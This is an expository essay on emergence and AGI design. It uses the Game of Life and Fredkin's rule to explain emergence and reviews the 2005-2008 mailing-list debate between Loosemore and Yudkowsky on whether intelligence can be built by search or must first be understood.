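# Can General Intelligence Be Found by Search, or Must Its Emergence Be Understood First?

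## What is being asked, and what the terms mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, at about the human level or above. Human brains have it, though no single neuron can solve much alone, so intelligence seems to arise from many simple parts interacting. Researchers disagree about how to engineer it. Some think that people can find working designs by trial and error. Others hold that builders must first understand how the parts produce the whole, and a third group doubts that anyone can reach that understanding.

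The most direct exchanges took place between 2005 and 2008, on blogs and on two mailing lists, SL4 and AGI, whose members discussed human-level AI and its possible consequences. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued there that nobody can derive intelligence from the rules governing its parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued that builders need to understand intelligence before they build it.

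Loosemore's case rests on the idea of a complex system, which has many interacting parts and whose overall, or global, behaviour is hard to work out from the local rules those parts follow. The local rules determine how each part responds to its neighbours. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006) describes systems of many simple, nearly identical elements that can do some computation, exchange messages and adapt.

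### A glider in the Game of Life

The standard small example is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised and which Loosemore later used in argument. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, gives the rules. The board is an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every tick all the cells change together:

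- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A live cell with any other number of live neighbours goes dead.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

These rules contain nothing about shapes or movement. The glider is a starting pattern of five live cells at (1,2), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2) and (3,3), where each pair gives the row, counted from the top, and then the column, counted from the left.

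```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4
. O . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . O .   O . O .   . . O .   . O . .   . . O .
O O O .   . O O .   O . O .   . . O O   . . . O
. . . .   . O . .   . O O .   . O O .   . O O O
```

At the first tick, (1,2) and (3,1) die because each has only one live neighbour, (2,3) and (3,2) respectively. The other three live cells each have two or three live neighbours and stay live. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and become live: (2,1), which touches (1,2), (3,1) and (3,2), and (4,2), which touches the whole bottom row of the glider. The dead cell in the middle, (2,2), stays dead because it touches all five live cells, which is too many. The remaining ticks can be worked out the same way.

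| Tick | Go dead (live neighbours) | Become live | Live cells afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,2) (one), (3,1) (one) | (2,1), (4,2) | (2,1), (2,3), (3,2), (3,3), (4,2) |
| 2 | (2,1) (one), (3,2) (four) | (3,1), (4,3) | (2,3), (3,1), (3,3), (4,2), (4,3) |
| 3 | (2,3) (one), (3,1) (one) | (2,2), (3,4) | (2,2), (3,3), (3,4), (4,2), (4,3) |
| 4 | (2,2) (one), (3,3) (four) | (2,3), (4,4) | (2,3), (3,4), (4,2), (4,3), (4,4) |

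Adding one to both coordinates of each starting cell gives the last line of the table. After four ticks, the same shape has reappeared one row down and one column to the right, although no cell has moved. Because the rules are the same everywhere on the board, the next four ticks must repeat this shift. We can therefore predict, without running the simulation, that on an otherwise empty board the glider will be a million cells further along the diagonal after four million ticks.

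### Checking, predicting and finding

Working through the table is an example of checking, because someone supplies a pattern and anyone with the rules and some patience can see what it does.

Predicting means saying what will arise without watching it arise, and it can be far harder. The R pentomino is another pattern of five cells, at (1,2), (1,3), (2,1), (2,2) and (3,2). When Gardner first wrote about Life in *Scientific American* in October 1970, Conway had followed the pattern for 460 ticks and still did not know how it would end. Programmers who ran it further saw it settle after 1,103 ticks, leaving debris and six gliders flying outward. Conway also conjectured, wrongly, that no finite pattern could grow forever.

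Finding works in the opposite direction, from a behaviour to a pattern or rule that produces it. Gardner called travelling figures "extremely hard to find", and Conway knew of four at the time. Conway's colleague Richard Guy noticed the glider in 1969 while the group was tracking the R pentomino; nobody had deduced it beforehand. Building an intelligence is a finding task, so even if we can check any candidate we are given, we still have to find one.

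Conway's choice of the rules was also a finding task. According to Gardner, Conway experimented for a long time before settling on them, and one of his aims was that there should be no simple proof that any particular starting pattern grows without limit. Because he chose the rules to make the game hard to predict, Life is good evidence that simple local rules can produce unpredictable behavior, but we can't infer much from it about how often they do.

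Other rules give way to mathematics. An analytic derivation works out global behaviour from local rules by reasoning, without running the system, and a rule that Edward Fredkin of MIT found around 1960 allows a complete one. In Fredkin's rule a cell has four neighbours (up, down, left and right) and is live at the next tick if an odd number of them are live now. Write 1 for live and 0 for dead. One tick then amounts to taking four copies of the board, shifting them one cell in each of the four directions, and adding them up, keeping only whether each total is odd or even. Call the shifts U, D, L and R, so that a tick is T = U + D + L + R. Two ticks are T², which multiplies out to U² + D² + L² + R² plus cross terms such as UD. Every cross term appears twice, so it adds an even number and vanishes. Squaring again gives the same result, and in general

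$$T^{2^n} = U^{2^n} + D^{2^n} + L^{2^n} + R^{2^n}.$$

After 2ⁿ ticks the board therefore holds four copies of the starting pattern, whatever that pattern is, each 2ⁿ cells from where the original stood. The copies do not overlap once 2ⁿ is at least the pattern's height and width. This fails in Life because Life's rule is not additive in this way. A dead cell comes to life if it has three live neighbours, but a fourth prevents it.

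Loosemore uses the term "global-local disconnect" for the absence of any analytic route from local rules to global behaviour. The physicist Stephen Wolfram popularized a related idea, computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if there is no faster way to learn its outcome than to run it step by step.

### Emergence

In the broadest sense of emergence, a whole has properties that its parts lack. For example, a glider in the Game of Life has a speed and a direction, though none of its cells do. Chalmers (2002) notes in *Varieties of Emergence* that this definition also covers filing cabinets and decks of cards, and he distinguishes two narrower ideas. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if the truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case. A phenomenon is weakly emergent if the truths about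 it are merely unexpected, given the principles of the lower level.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines the weak kind more strictly. In a system S whose parts follow a local rule D, a large-scale state P is weakly emergent if and only if someone can derive P from D and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. (In Life the only external condition is the starting pattern.) The definition doesn't depend on surprise or human limits, since on Bedau's account even a calculator of unlimited power would have to simulate the system to derive P.

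The glider shows that the two definitions differ. Chalmers counts gliders as weakly emergent because the rules would not lead us to expect them. Bedau's definition includes the final size of the R pentomino but excludes the glider's distant future, which can be worked out from four ticks. His definition matters more to engineers because it concerns what they have to do to find something out. It is also hard to show that a case meets it, because that requires that no shortcut exists, and the usual evidence is that nobody has found one.

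None of these definitions explains anything by itself. In *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky complained that people say "intelligence is emergent" as though that explained it.

Physicists had met the same gap between parts and wholes. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone can therefore reconstruct the world from them. His example was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it for 30 years before they did so, but they lacked a concept at the level of the whole material. Both camps can use this history. It counts against deriving a complex whole from a list of laws, but it also shows that physicists reached a real theory of such a whole after they had seen the phenomenon and knew what needed explaining.

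Such theories usually rely on coarse-graining, which means describing a system with fewer, larger-scale variables and ignoring the finer detail. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of fluids, where pressure and total mass replace the position and momentum of every molecule. Coarse-graining also works to some extent in Life. Bedau points out that anyone who watches enough random starting boards can measure how often a glider soon appears, and so learn a small statistical law that applies to the next board. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) tested coarse-grained models of Life more systematically. Simple models of average behaviour predicted well once fitted to simulation data, but a model built up from the local rules failed. So an experimenter may be able to learn a system's large-scale laws even when they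 are hard to derive from its local rules.

Life is also an imperfect stand-in for a mind because the two emerge differently. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, where simple parts following simple rules produce complicated behaviour, from "knowledge-in" emergence, where a system draws structure from a rich environment. Life is an example of the first kind, while brains and trained AI models are examples of the second. Writers on AI also call an ability emergent when larger models show it and smaller ones of the same kind appear to lack it. Krakauer and colleagues think a jump in test scores alone isn't enough to justify the term.

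### From blind enumeration to full derivation

Search means finding a design by generating candidates and testing them. In the simplest kind, blind search, earlier results do not guide the choice of the next candidate. Suppose we are searching for a pattern that travels. A three-by-three box can hold 512 patterns, and 16 of them are gliders (four phases in each of four directions), so testing every pattern finds one almost immediately. A ten-by-ten box can hold 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer testing a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years to test them all.

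Guided search uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Evolution does this by keeping the candidates that do best, making altered copies and testing again. It depends on stepping stones, which are intermediate designs that earn a reward, or at least survive, so that the search can build on them. One design that is a single cell short of the glider is a poor stepping stone. Without the cell at (3,1), the other four turn into a motionless square within two ticks, so a test for movement would give no credit for having four of the five cells right.

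Gradient-guided training, the usual way to train a neural network, needs a design with numbers that can be adjusted by small amounts. The trainer calculates how a slight change in each number would affect the error, then shifts all the numbers a little in the direction that reduces it. This doesn't work on a cell in the Game of Life, which is either on or off and can't be changed slightly. Gradient-guided training gets far more guidance from each test than evolution does, but it too can produce a working system that the builder can't explain.

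In planned experimentation, a researcher runs each test partly to learn from it. The researcher varies one feature across many systems, looks for a regularity like Bedau's law of gliders, and uses it to decide what to build next. Theory can also help a search without replacing it. Conway proved that no pattern can travel diagonally faster than one cell every four ticks, so nobody needs to search for one. Full derivation, at the far end of the range, means reasoning from the wanted behaviour to the local rules that will produce it. Someone who wanted self-copying patterns might in principle have derived Fredkin's rule this way.

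How close anyone can get to that end depends on the intelligibility of intelligence, meaning the degree to which efficient general intelligence follows from a few simple principles rather than many special tricks.

### Four separate questions

**Can search reach general intelligence at all?** Natural selection produced human brains, which suggests that search can. But this inference has to allow for a selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave observers. Wherever evolution failed to produce intelligence, nobody is there to record the failure.

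**Can it do so with the resources available?** Enumerating the ten-by-ten box is certain to find every traveller in it, but would take more resources than anyone could ever have. *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, an SL4 reply from October 2005, raised this objection to testing large numbers of AI designs. It argued that anyone who tests 100 designs in a week must specify them very simply or make them nearly alike, so the search will be either coarse or very slow.

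**Does building general intelligence require a theory of it?** Guy found the glider without a theory. But even if a search could succeed without theory, it may need some theory to be practical, so this question is tied to how many resources the search requires.

**Does vouching for a system's behaviour require a theory?** A builder may have a system that passes every test and still not know what it will do next. In the Game of Life, Conway watched the R pentomino for 460 ticks but could not say whether it would ever settle. The glider returns to its original shape every four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal, so we can be sure it will keep moving that way for ever on an otherwise empty board. That guarantee doesn't extend to boards with other patterns, some of which destroy any glider that runs into them. *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, an SL4 post from September 2005, described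 the same worry about AI, that a system may run well for a while on knowledge its programmers supplied and then gradually seize up.

A person can consistently believe that search will produce general intelligence with little computation and without a theory, and that nobody should rely on the result until a theory exists. Proving that search would take too much computation does not establish that a theory is available.

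## The argument that intelligence cannot be derived from rules for its parts

Years after the mailing-list debates, Loosemore was still referring critics to a paper he had written for a 2006 workshop on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*. The argument goes back to two posts he sent to SL4 in September 2005, and it has four steps:

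1. When parts interact in certain tangled ways, the whole system often shows regularities that nobody can derive from the rules for the parts.
2. Every serious design for an AGI contains parts that interact in those ways.
3. The intelligence of a working AGI will therefore probably have no analytic relation to its local rules.
4. So a designer cannot start from the intelligent behaviour they want and reason back to rules that will produce it.

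Loosemore objected to the way most researchers were pursuing AGI, but he said in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* that he believed other approaches would succeed.

### What he took from the Game of Life

Loosemore drew his evidence from complex-systems research. He sorted systems of many adaptive parts by how they behave once started. Most behave chaotically, and some lock into one state almost at once. A few settle into ordered behaviour that does not seem to follow from the local rules, and he called only these "complex". He took it as evidence of how loosely local rules and global behaviour are connected that the same global patterns recur in systems with very different local rules. This could also encourage theorists, because a coarse-grained description may be able to capture a pattern that doesn't depend on the details.

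*The Relevance of Complex Systems* uses the Game of Life as its simplest case. It argues that no function exists that takes the rules of Life and returns every regular form that appears in it, including gliders. Its reasoning is that mathematicians can solve only a tiny fraction of the equations they can write down, and that many mathematicians think the rest are impossible to solve, not merely difficult.

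This is a very demanding standard, because he asked for all the forms at once. Anyone can work out a single glider's future from four ticks, and an engineer needs one working design, not every possible design. Even if the function he described doesn't exist, people may still be able to derive a particular useful form.

By October 2007, Loosemore was putting the question in a form closer to engineering, asking whether Conway could have written down the patterns he wanted and then worked out the rules that would generate them. Loosemore contrasted this with Newton's account of the planets. Astronomers had observed that the orbits are ellipses, and Newton guessed that gravity weakens with the square of distance, then proved that such a force produces elliptical orbits. Loosemore thought the guess was possible only because the link between law and orbit is so compact. If the orbits had been a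 bizarre shape produced by exchanges among five million species of particle, Newton would have had no way to reach a hypothesis worth testing.

Another member of the AGI list objected that running many simulations and looking for patterns is a way of explaining those patterns. Loosemore replied that this kind of explanation would have been useless to Conway, because it doesn't show how to work back from a desired pattern to the rule that produces it. That seems right about derivation. But Conway did find rules that broadly did what he wanted by experimenting, so Life is a better example of the limits of derivation than of the limits of design.

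Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AGI design called Novamente, held a milder view of emergence. Michael Wilson (2005), in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, quotes Goertzel's definition of an unpredictable emergent phenomenon as a behaviour of the whole that we know we could in principle predict from the parts, but only with an extremely large amount of computation. Loosemore later moved some way towards this view. He wrote in a message to the AGI list that he did not need a proof of irreducibility, since he claimed only that emergent properties can be *practically* impossible to work with. This claim is easier to defend than his statement that the function for Life does not exist, but it leaves open how much computation a prediction would need and whether an approximate one would do.

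### Four features that lead to complexity

To apply any of this to AI, Loosemore needed a way to recognise a complex system from its parts, before anyone had built the whole. In April 2008 he listed four features on his blog:

- **Memory.** A part uses stored information about its past when it settles what to do next.
- **Development.** A part changes its character over time, for example by adapting.
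- **Identity.** The result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, and not only on their type.
- **Nonlinearity.** The functions that describe a part's behaviour are deeply nonlinear, so the effects of two causes do not simply add up.

Traders in a market have all four features. They remember past prices, learn from their losses, treat a trusted partner differently from a stranger, and may ignore nine small price falls and then panic at the tenth. Loosemore wrote that these features are enough. He challenged readers to find a system that anyone understands, natural or engineered, whose components interact in all four ways. He added that no engineer had ever tried to give an artificial system of this kind an overall behaviour chosen in advance.

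Life, one of the two grid games from the previous section, shows that a system can be complex without having all four features on the list. Its cells remember nothing beyond their present state, never adapt, and are interchangeable, yet the game is hard to predict. Life's rule is nonlinear, while Fredkin's rule, which is additive, has a complete solution. Loosemore accepted that complexity doesn't require all four features. He said elsewhere that the common element in complex systems is very hard to define, that no fixed set of features always produces complexity, and that "tangled and nonlinear" was only his summary of that element.

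A member of the AGI list argued that the four features together do not prevent engineers from designing systems that work. He was sure that engineers had built many AI systems with all four, and that these worked roughly as planned after some experimentation. His proposed examples included Soar and LIDA, which each apply a single architecture for learning and behaviour to many kinds of problem. He also mentioned Google's search system, which stores information, adapts its indexes, distinguishes individual users and makes many nonlinear decisions. It had by then run stably for about ten years.

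Loosemore answered that he had claimed only that nobody can extend narrow AI, meaning AI for limited tasks, into an AGI, not that narrow AI could not work. He argued that complexity would dominate once a system ran on its own for a lifetime in a general environment and had to work out for itself what its symbols meant. Researchers had hidden this problem, he said, by "mollycoddling" their programs, running them for short periods in simple settings.

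His critic pointed out that the blog had contained no such limit and had referred to any system with these features, engineered or natural. The critic also complained that Loosemore didn't indicate how large a system has to be, or how much of each feature it needs, before design fails. This objection is strong, because after Loosemore's revision no working system short of an AGI can count against his argument, and designers can no longer use the four features to judge when to worry. The critic granted that getting all the parts of a large AGI to work together automatically might be extremely hard. But he had thought so for years, and he believed Loosemore had added only a greater degree of doubt.

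### Does every design for intelligence contain them?

Loosemore thought that anyone who looked closely at the proposals for building an AGI would find the four features. If a design seemed to lack them, he said, its author had usually avoided discussing how the system would develop. A core of logical or probabilistic reasoning might well be as predictable as an ordinary program, but an AGI also has to acquire new concepts and connect its internal symbols to things in the world, a problem that AI researchers call grounding. He expected the complexity to enter through the machinery for learning and perception.

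Goertzel largely agreed. He accepted that AGI systems contain a lot of complexity, which probably makes it intractable for people to tune all of a system's parameters from outside, but he argued that an intelligent system can tune itself. If a component that tunes another had to be as complex as its target, it would need an equally complex tuner of its own, and so on without end. Goertzel proposed that a tuner can be slightly less complex than its target. A chain of tuners would then get simpler at each step, presumably until it reached one that people could adjust by hand. He acknowledged that this was a conceptual argument without a formal definition of complexity and that it would not hold for every system, but said that Loosemore had no proof of the contrary either.

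Loosemore replied with two imaginary designs. In the first, the system stores statements with explicit truth values, such as "I like cats" with a value of 0.9. Suppose this machinery fails once the system grows large. In the second, the symbols hold quantities with no obvious interpretation instead of truth values, and what we would call a truth value appears only when an external operator acts on a group of connected symbols. If only designs like the second can work, then tuning a system that starts with explicit truth values will never make it work, because changing its parameters cannot replace its architecture.

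James Ratcliff, another member of the list, doubted that the two designs were so different. He argued that the 0.9 would itself be a temporary result, which the system would calculate from other facts, such as that the speaker has said he likes cats and is fond of one called Rosemary. He thought that any way of representing knowledge would need some parameter tuning, and added that nobody had shown whether either kind of design could scale up to an AGI.

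Loosemore was right that changing parameters is different from changing an architecture, and this limits Goertzel's proposal as stated. However, his example doesn't show how likely this problem is, because it assumes that explicit truth values fail. It also leaves open whether a system could learn to alter its own architecture. Loosemore concluded that AGI designs would have to become flexible "at the design level".

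A blogger who had read the workshop paper raised a different doubt in March 2008. He accepted that complex systems exist and that intelligence involves them, but he thought a program could be unpredictable and still be designed logically. If the builder of a program that searches for the best plan could work out the answer from its rules without running it, nobody would need the program. Its output is unpredictable because it does useful work. He did concede to Loosemore that programs for really hard problems have to approximate, and that good approximations often don't follow from the statement of the problem, so builders of an AGI might have to find them by experiment. A less patient commenter on the blog replied that programmers have known since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s that they can't in general predict what a program will do from its text, and they still write programs that work.

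Loosemore replied that the blogger had misread him. He was arguing that the low-level mechanisms of an intelligent system interact in ways that almost always produce regularities nobody can analyse. The blogger had taken him to mean that intelligent behaviour requires complicated algorithms whose results are hard to prove, an argument open to the easy answer that algorithms keep improving.

This reply answers the point about planning better than the point about programming. Programmers succeed partly because they divide a program into parts that affect one another only in limited, specified ways. In Loosemore's terms, they avoid tangles. The disagreement is therefore about whether a builder can also keep an AGI's learning machinery untangled. Loosemore thought the attempts so far suggested that a builder can't, but attempts that stop short of an AGI can't settle the question.

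### Ptolemy and the Bayesians

On SL4, Loosemore mainly criticized the Bayesian approach, whose supporters base their account of intelligence on probability theory. A Bayesian system holds degrees of belief and revises them using Bayes' theorem, a formula for how much evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Loosemore did not deny that this might describe good reasoning from the outside, but he complained that the approach's supporters mistook a description of the whole system for the mechanism inside it.

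Loosemore compared them to Ptolemaic astronomers, who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe and explained the planets' movements with epicycles, which are circles whose centres travel along other circles. With enough epicycles, an astronomer can match almost any path. Yudkowsky had offered to show how an ideal Bayesian reasoner with infinite computing power would handle any subtlety of intelligence that Loosemore named. Loosemore answered that a Ptolemaic astronomer could have made the same offer with an infinite number of epicycles and would still have been wrong about what moves the planets.

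Yudkowsky replied that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler, and that even someone who has to approximate an ellipse with epicycles should know that the true orbit is an ellipse. Loosemore then turned to Copernicus's Sun-centred model. Quoting an astronomy textbook, he noted that no observation at the time favoured it over Ptolemy's model, and that it needed at least as many circles. Copernicus had to appeal to simplicity, and Loosemore made a similar appeal. He argued that an AGI built from Bayesian parts that also reasoned in a Bayesian way as a whole would behave similarly at both levels. Complex-systems researchers had never seen such a system, he said, so it would be a freak that we should not believe in without evidence.

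How much this proves depends on which systems one surveys. The field Loosemore relied on collects systems whose global behaviour is surprising, so its examples can be expected to rarely behave alike at the level of the parts and the whole. Wilson thought a builder could make the two levels match deliberately by combining rational components within a rational framework, though he had not yet demonstrated it. The history of astronomy is also awkward for Loosemore. Kepler's ellipses replaced the epicycles, and Newton then derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation, which is the kind of success Loosemore expected AI researchers not to have.

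Loosemore was more tentative than his tone suggested. In a postscript to the 2006 collection, he wrote that he saw overwhelming indications that a full Bayesian AGI would be complex, but he did not insist that it *must* be. If it turned out otherwise, he wrote, that would be "extraordinarily interesting". He was firmer about safety, arguing that if working AGIs are complex, nobody can give an absolute guarantee that one will be friendly to people, although weaker indications might be available.

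### The concept-builders

In 2008 Loosemore told the AGI list that people kept misunderstanding the problem, and he gave a hypothetical example of the damage it might cause. In his example, evolution, while improving simple nervous systems, arrives at a mechanism he called "organized mayhem", which is made of "concept-builder" units. The units constantly compete with one another, though most are dormant at any given moment. Occasionally a unit spawns new ones, or locks onto a small cluster of other units and responds to whatever they do.

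Someone who looks inside such a system, as people do to a limited extent by introspection, sees a lot of order. The units seem to represent concepts, such as *chair*, *upside-down* or *desperation*. When units spawn a new one, two existing concepts seem to have combined into a third. An engineer who sees this will naturally want to build a tidier version that gives each unit a precise meaning, forms new concepts by clear rules, and removes the competition, which looks like waste left behind by evolution.

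But in Loosemore's story the original worked *because* its mechanisms competed. He compared it to an ecology, where species stay in balance without cooperating to do so. If some of the competing mechanisms are removed, the intelligence of the whole collapses.

Loosemore stressed that most of the system might make sense, perhaps 99% of it, with only 1% seeming to serve no purpose. In his answer to the blogger, he described the same possibility as a few "funky" mechanisms maintaining parameters that mean nothing at the level of thoughts and concepts but hold the system together. An engineer might hope to build the sensible 99%, find out what is missing and then add it. Loosemore thought this would fail because knowing what the missing mechanisms do would not indicate what they look like. The engineer might as well check every possible mechanism in turn. Worse, the sensible 99% might be a design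 that no addition could bring up to human level.

He saw three choices for a builder:

- **Build a tidy system and hope that it works.** Loosemore thought most AI researchers were doing this. If intelligence depends on the odd 1%, they will never succeed.
- **Build a tidy system and then hunt for whatever is missing.** He put Goertzel here. This could conceivably work, but it might take a computer the size of a planet and as much time as evolution needed.
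- **Stay as close as possible to the human cognitive system.** Evolution has already done the expensive part, so if builders get near enough, they may be able to close the remaining gap by adjusting parameters.

Loosemore therefore rejected blind search as firmly as he rejected derivation. He guessed that finding the missing part might take less effort than evolution did, but said that even a billionth of evolution's effort would take forever. Animals have had nervous systems for more than half a billion years, so a billionth of that effort would still occupy his planet-sized computer for about six months.

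His case against searching for the mechanism has a gap. He argued that a mechanism's appearance gives no clue to its function, which would stop an engineer from deducing it. But a guided search doesn't need such a clue if partial versions of the mechanism already help a little. In his own story, such versions must have existed, since the concept-builders evolved without anyone understanding them. There may be none that can be reached from the engineer's tidy design, but the only reason Loosemore gave for thinking so was the possibility that no addition would help.

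The advice to stay close to the human design has a similar weakness. If nobody can tell which 1% matters, nobody can tell whether a copy has left it out. Another member of the AGI list doubted that getting close would be enough, since a monkey's brain is already close to a human one. He also thought people could narrow down the trial and error with tools and accumulated knowledge that evolution never had.

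Loosemore presented this as an argument about risk. He did not claim that intelligence definitely depends on a strange 1%, and he thought nobody could ever measure the chance that it does. He concluded that researchers should assume that it does, because ignoring a real problem would be so damaging. He also thought that fifty years of AI, with its promising starts and stalled projects, looked just as one would expect if he were right. That history does fit his view, but it would have looked much the same if researchers had simply lacked computing power.

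### Theoretical psychology

Loosemore proposed a programme of experiments, which he called "theoretical psychology", as an alternative to derivation and blind search. Researchers would use what they know of human thought to choose mechanisms, then build and test a large number of systems instead of spending years on one carefully argued design. The tests were meant to reveal how local mechanisms relate to global performance, since nobody could work that out beforehand. For example, a researcher might build a thousand versions of the concept-builder system that differ only in how strongly the units compete, record which versions form useful new concepts, and use any regularity in the results to guide the design of the next thousand.

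In *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto*, Loosemore (2013) developed the method and extended it to the study of human minds. By then he was calling human cognition a "partial" complex system, which fits the picture of a mechanism that can be mostly, but not entirely, understood. He argued that psychologists go wrong by looking for the best model of each ability separately, because the best separate models of memory, language and vision may never fit together into one theory. He wanted them instead to write generators, which are programs with adjustable parameters that each produce a whole family of models. A framework, or first sketch of a unified theory, would connect the generators, and researchers would then look for models from different families that satisfy one another's constraints. He added that this work would need a new class of software tools.

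This partly answers the SL4 objection that designs tested in bulk must be either very simple or nearly alike. Loosemore's designs would be nearly alike on purpose, since all of them would be close to the human design. But the approach then depends entirely on having chosen the right range of designs to test, and the experiments may not reveal a wrong choice.

As evidence for the method, he said in the workshop paper that researchers had tried something similar a few times before and had quickly got impressive results. He probably had in mind the connectionism of the 1980s, in which researchers modelled thought with networks of simple, neuron-like units. The framework in the 2013 chapter is a generalized form of connectionism, and the chapter cites several of the movement's best-known works. One is James McClelland and David Rumelhart's 1981 model of how people recognise letters. Its units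 for strokes, letters and words excite and inhibit one another, and together they reproduce the finding that people identify a letter more easily inside a word than by itself. The chapter also cites the Boltzmann machine of 1985, which learns by adjusting the connections between randomly switching units, and the 1986 paper that made backpropagation widely known.

These are good examples of research that took hints from the brain, built systems and watched what they did. They are weaker examples of working without derivation, because the inventors of backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, derived it with ordinary calculus. That gave them the rule by which the network learns, but they had to run the network to find out what it would learn.

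## The argument that builders must first understand intelligence

Loosemore wanted researchers to experiment because he thought nobody could figure out intelligence beforehand. Yudkowsky thought instead that researchers who don't know how intelligence works should find out before they try to build it. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

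Yudkowsky often argued both that people are unlikely to build an intelligence they don't understand and that, even if they succeed, they can't vouch for what it will do. The first claim has fared much worse than the second.

### Does "emergent" explain anything?

In *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky accepted the verb "emerges" but objected to the noun "emergence" as an explanation. Someone who says that gravity emerges from the curvature of spacetime is referring to general relativity, a mathematical model that makes predictions and could turn out to be wrong. But nobody would accept "arisence", a noun made from "arises", as an explanation of gravity. He thought "emergence" explained intelligence no better, because learning that intelligence is emergent gives us no reason to expect any mind to behave differently.

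He proposed deleting "emergent" from a sentence such as "intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing", or replacing it with "magical", to test whether the new sentence rules out anything different. He also thought the usual definition of emergence was too broad, because if a phenomenon is emergent whenever it arises from the interaction of smaller parts, everything larger than a quark is emergent.

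DragonGod, a member of the discussion site LessWrong, answered him ten years later in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* by comparing "emergent" with "recursive". A recursive procedure solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of it. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by separating the small items from the large ones and sorting each group the same way. Knowing that quicksort is recursive isn't enough to write it, but someone searching for it could ignore every procedure that isn't recursive. DragonGod argued that calling consciousness emergent is informative in the same way, because it implies that single neurons are not conscious to any degree, which could turn out to be false.

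One commenter replied that on this definition a brain's weight is emergent too, since the brain weighs more than a kilogram and no neuron does. Another recalled Yudkowsky's 2009 complaint that everyone who defended the word gave it a different meaning. Chalmers's and Bedau's definitions, which classify the glider differently, support that complaint. *Emergence Spirals*, a 2025 critique, proposes measures of emergence that are easier to quantify.

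DragonGod was right that the word "emergence" carries some information, but it is little help to builders because it mainly rules out searching for a single intelligent neuron, which few people were doing.

Loosemore's argument mostly escapes this criticism, because he used emergence to predict that a common way of designing AI would fail, not to explain intelligence. Yudkowsky did press him on this in 2005, asking for one technical insight from the field, which Yudkowsky called chaos theory, that would improve anyone's guesses about something observable. Loosemore answered in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* that chaos theory was a different subject with no relevance to AI. Two weeks later Wilson wrote that nobody had yet met the challenge with a real example of complexity theory doing something useful. That was a fair complaint about the field's record, but a true warning that a method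 won't work can be valuable even if the person giving it has no better method.

### Five ways around the problem

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, posted in December 2008, Yudkowsky turned from the word to the research plans. It opens with a conversation in which a layman praises neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it can't be what makes the networks work. This is true, but the man could have made the better point that a method that doesn't require understanding can be useful where nobody has any.

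The post then lists five proposals for building AI:

1. Buy a computer that performs as many operations per second as a human brain, and run the best available neural-network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for the Internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Program a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer and let it reason about them.
4. Scan a human brain in detail and build a duplicate from copies of its parts.
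5. Use an enormous amount of computing power to evolve an AI, as natural selection evolved the brain.

According to Yudkowsky, all five let people believe they can build an AI without knowing how intelligence works. He compared this to imagining you could hit the problem with a very big rock. One of his acquaintances kept insisting that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and would arrive as soon as someone was willing to spend it.

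He added that such a belief is "not necessarily false". He wrote that brain copying and simulated evolution would both eventually work, given enough time and resources. Evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon, and might have to simulate a quintillion planets instead of one. This concession means that understanding is not strictly necessary for building an intelligence, so Yudkowsky's first claim has to be about likelihood and the time and resources required. He did not say that the other three proposals, including the one about neural networks, would eventually work.

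His main argument was that people who don't know how intelligence works tend to see it as chaotic and impenetrable, and then feel that they *know* the problem is intractable, when they only know that they are ignorant. In a public debate in 2011, he compared building a mind to building a star. We know why a star would be hard to build, because we know that it takes a very large amount of interstellar hydrogen gathered in one place. When we ask ourselves how to build a mind, no plan comes to us, and we experience this as extreme difficulty. But he said we don't know that the problem is difficult "apart from being confusing".

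This ignorance is a good reason to distrust both people who say intelligence is too complicated to understand and people who say it is simple. In that debate Yudkowsky also said the answer was probably not very complicated in an absolute sense, and he needed separate evidence for that claim.

He drew on the history of science. He suggested that most alchemists did not think they lacked a science of chemistry. They memorised what acids do to various substances and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was hard to make. Once scientists understood matter, the work became much easier, and they could tell which goals were out of reach. He thought AI researchers were still in the alchemists' position. The connectionists had attacked logic-based AI for years without asking how its deductions were supposed to produce intelligence, because they could not have answered the same question about their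 own networks.

The comparison with alchemy is imperfect, because AI researchers know that intelligence is possible. Brains exist, and an unthinking process produced them. Alchemists could never have turned lead into gold by mixing substances, because chemical reactions don't change one element into another, but they didn't know that.

One reader objected that the field had already outgrown most of this. The reader said that serious researchers now studied statistical learning directly, and that "neural" survived mainly in the name of a conference. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He admired statistical learning because researchers can often say, in abstract terms, what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. This is a fairly modest standard of understanding, since a researcher could meet it by understanding the learning method without knowing what a trained system has learned.

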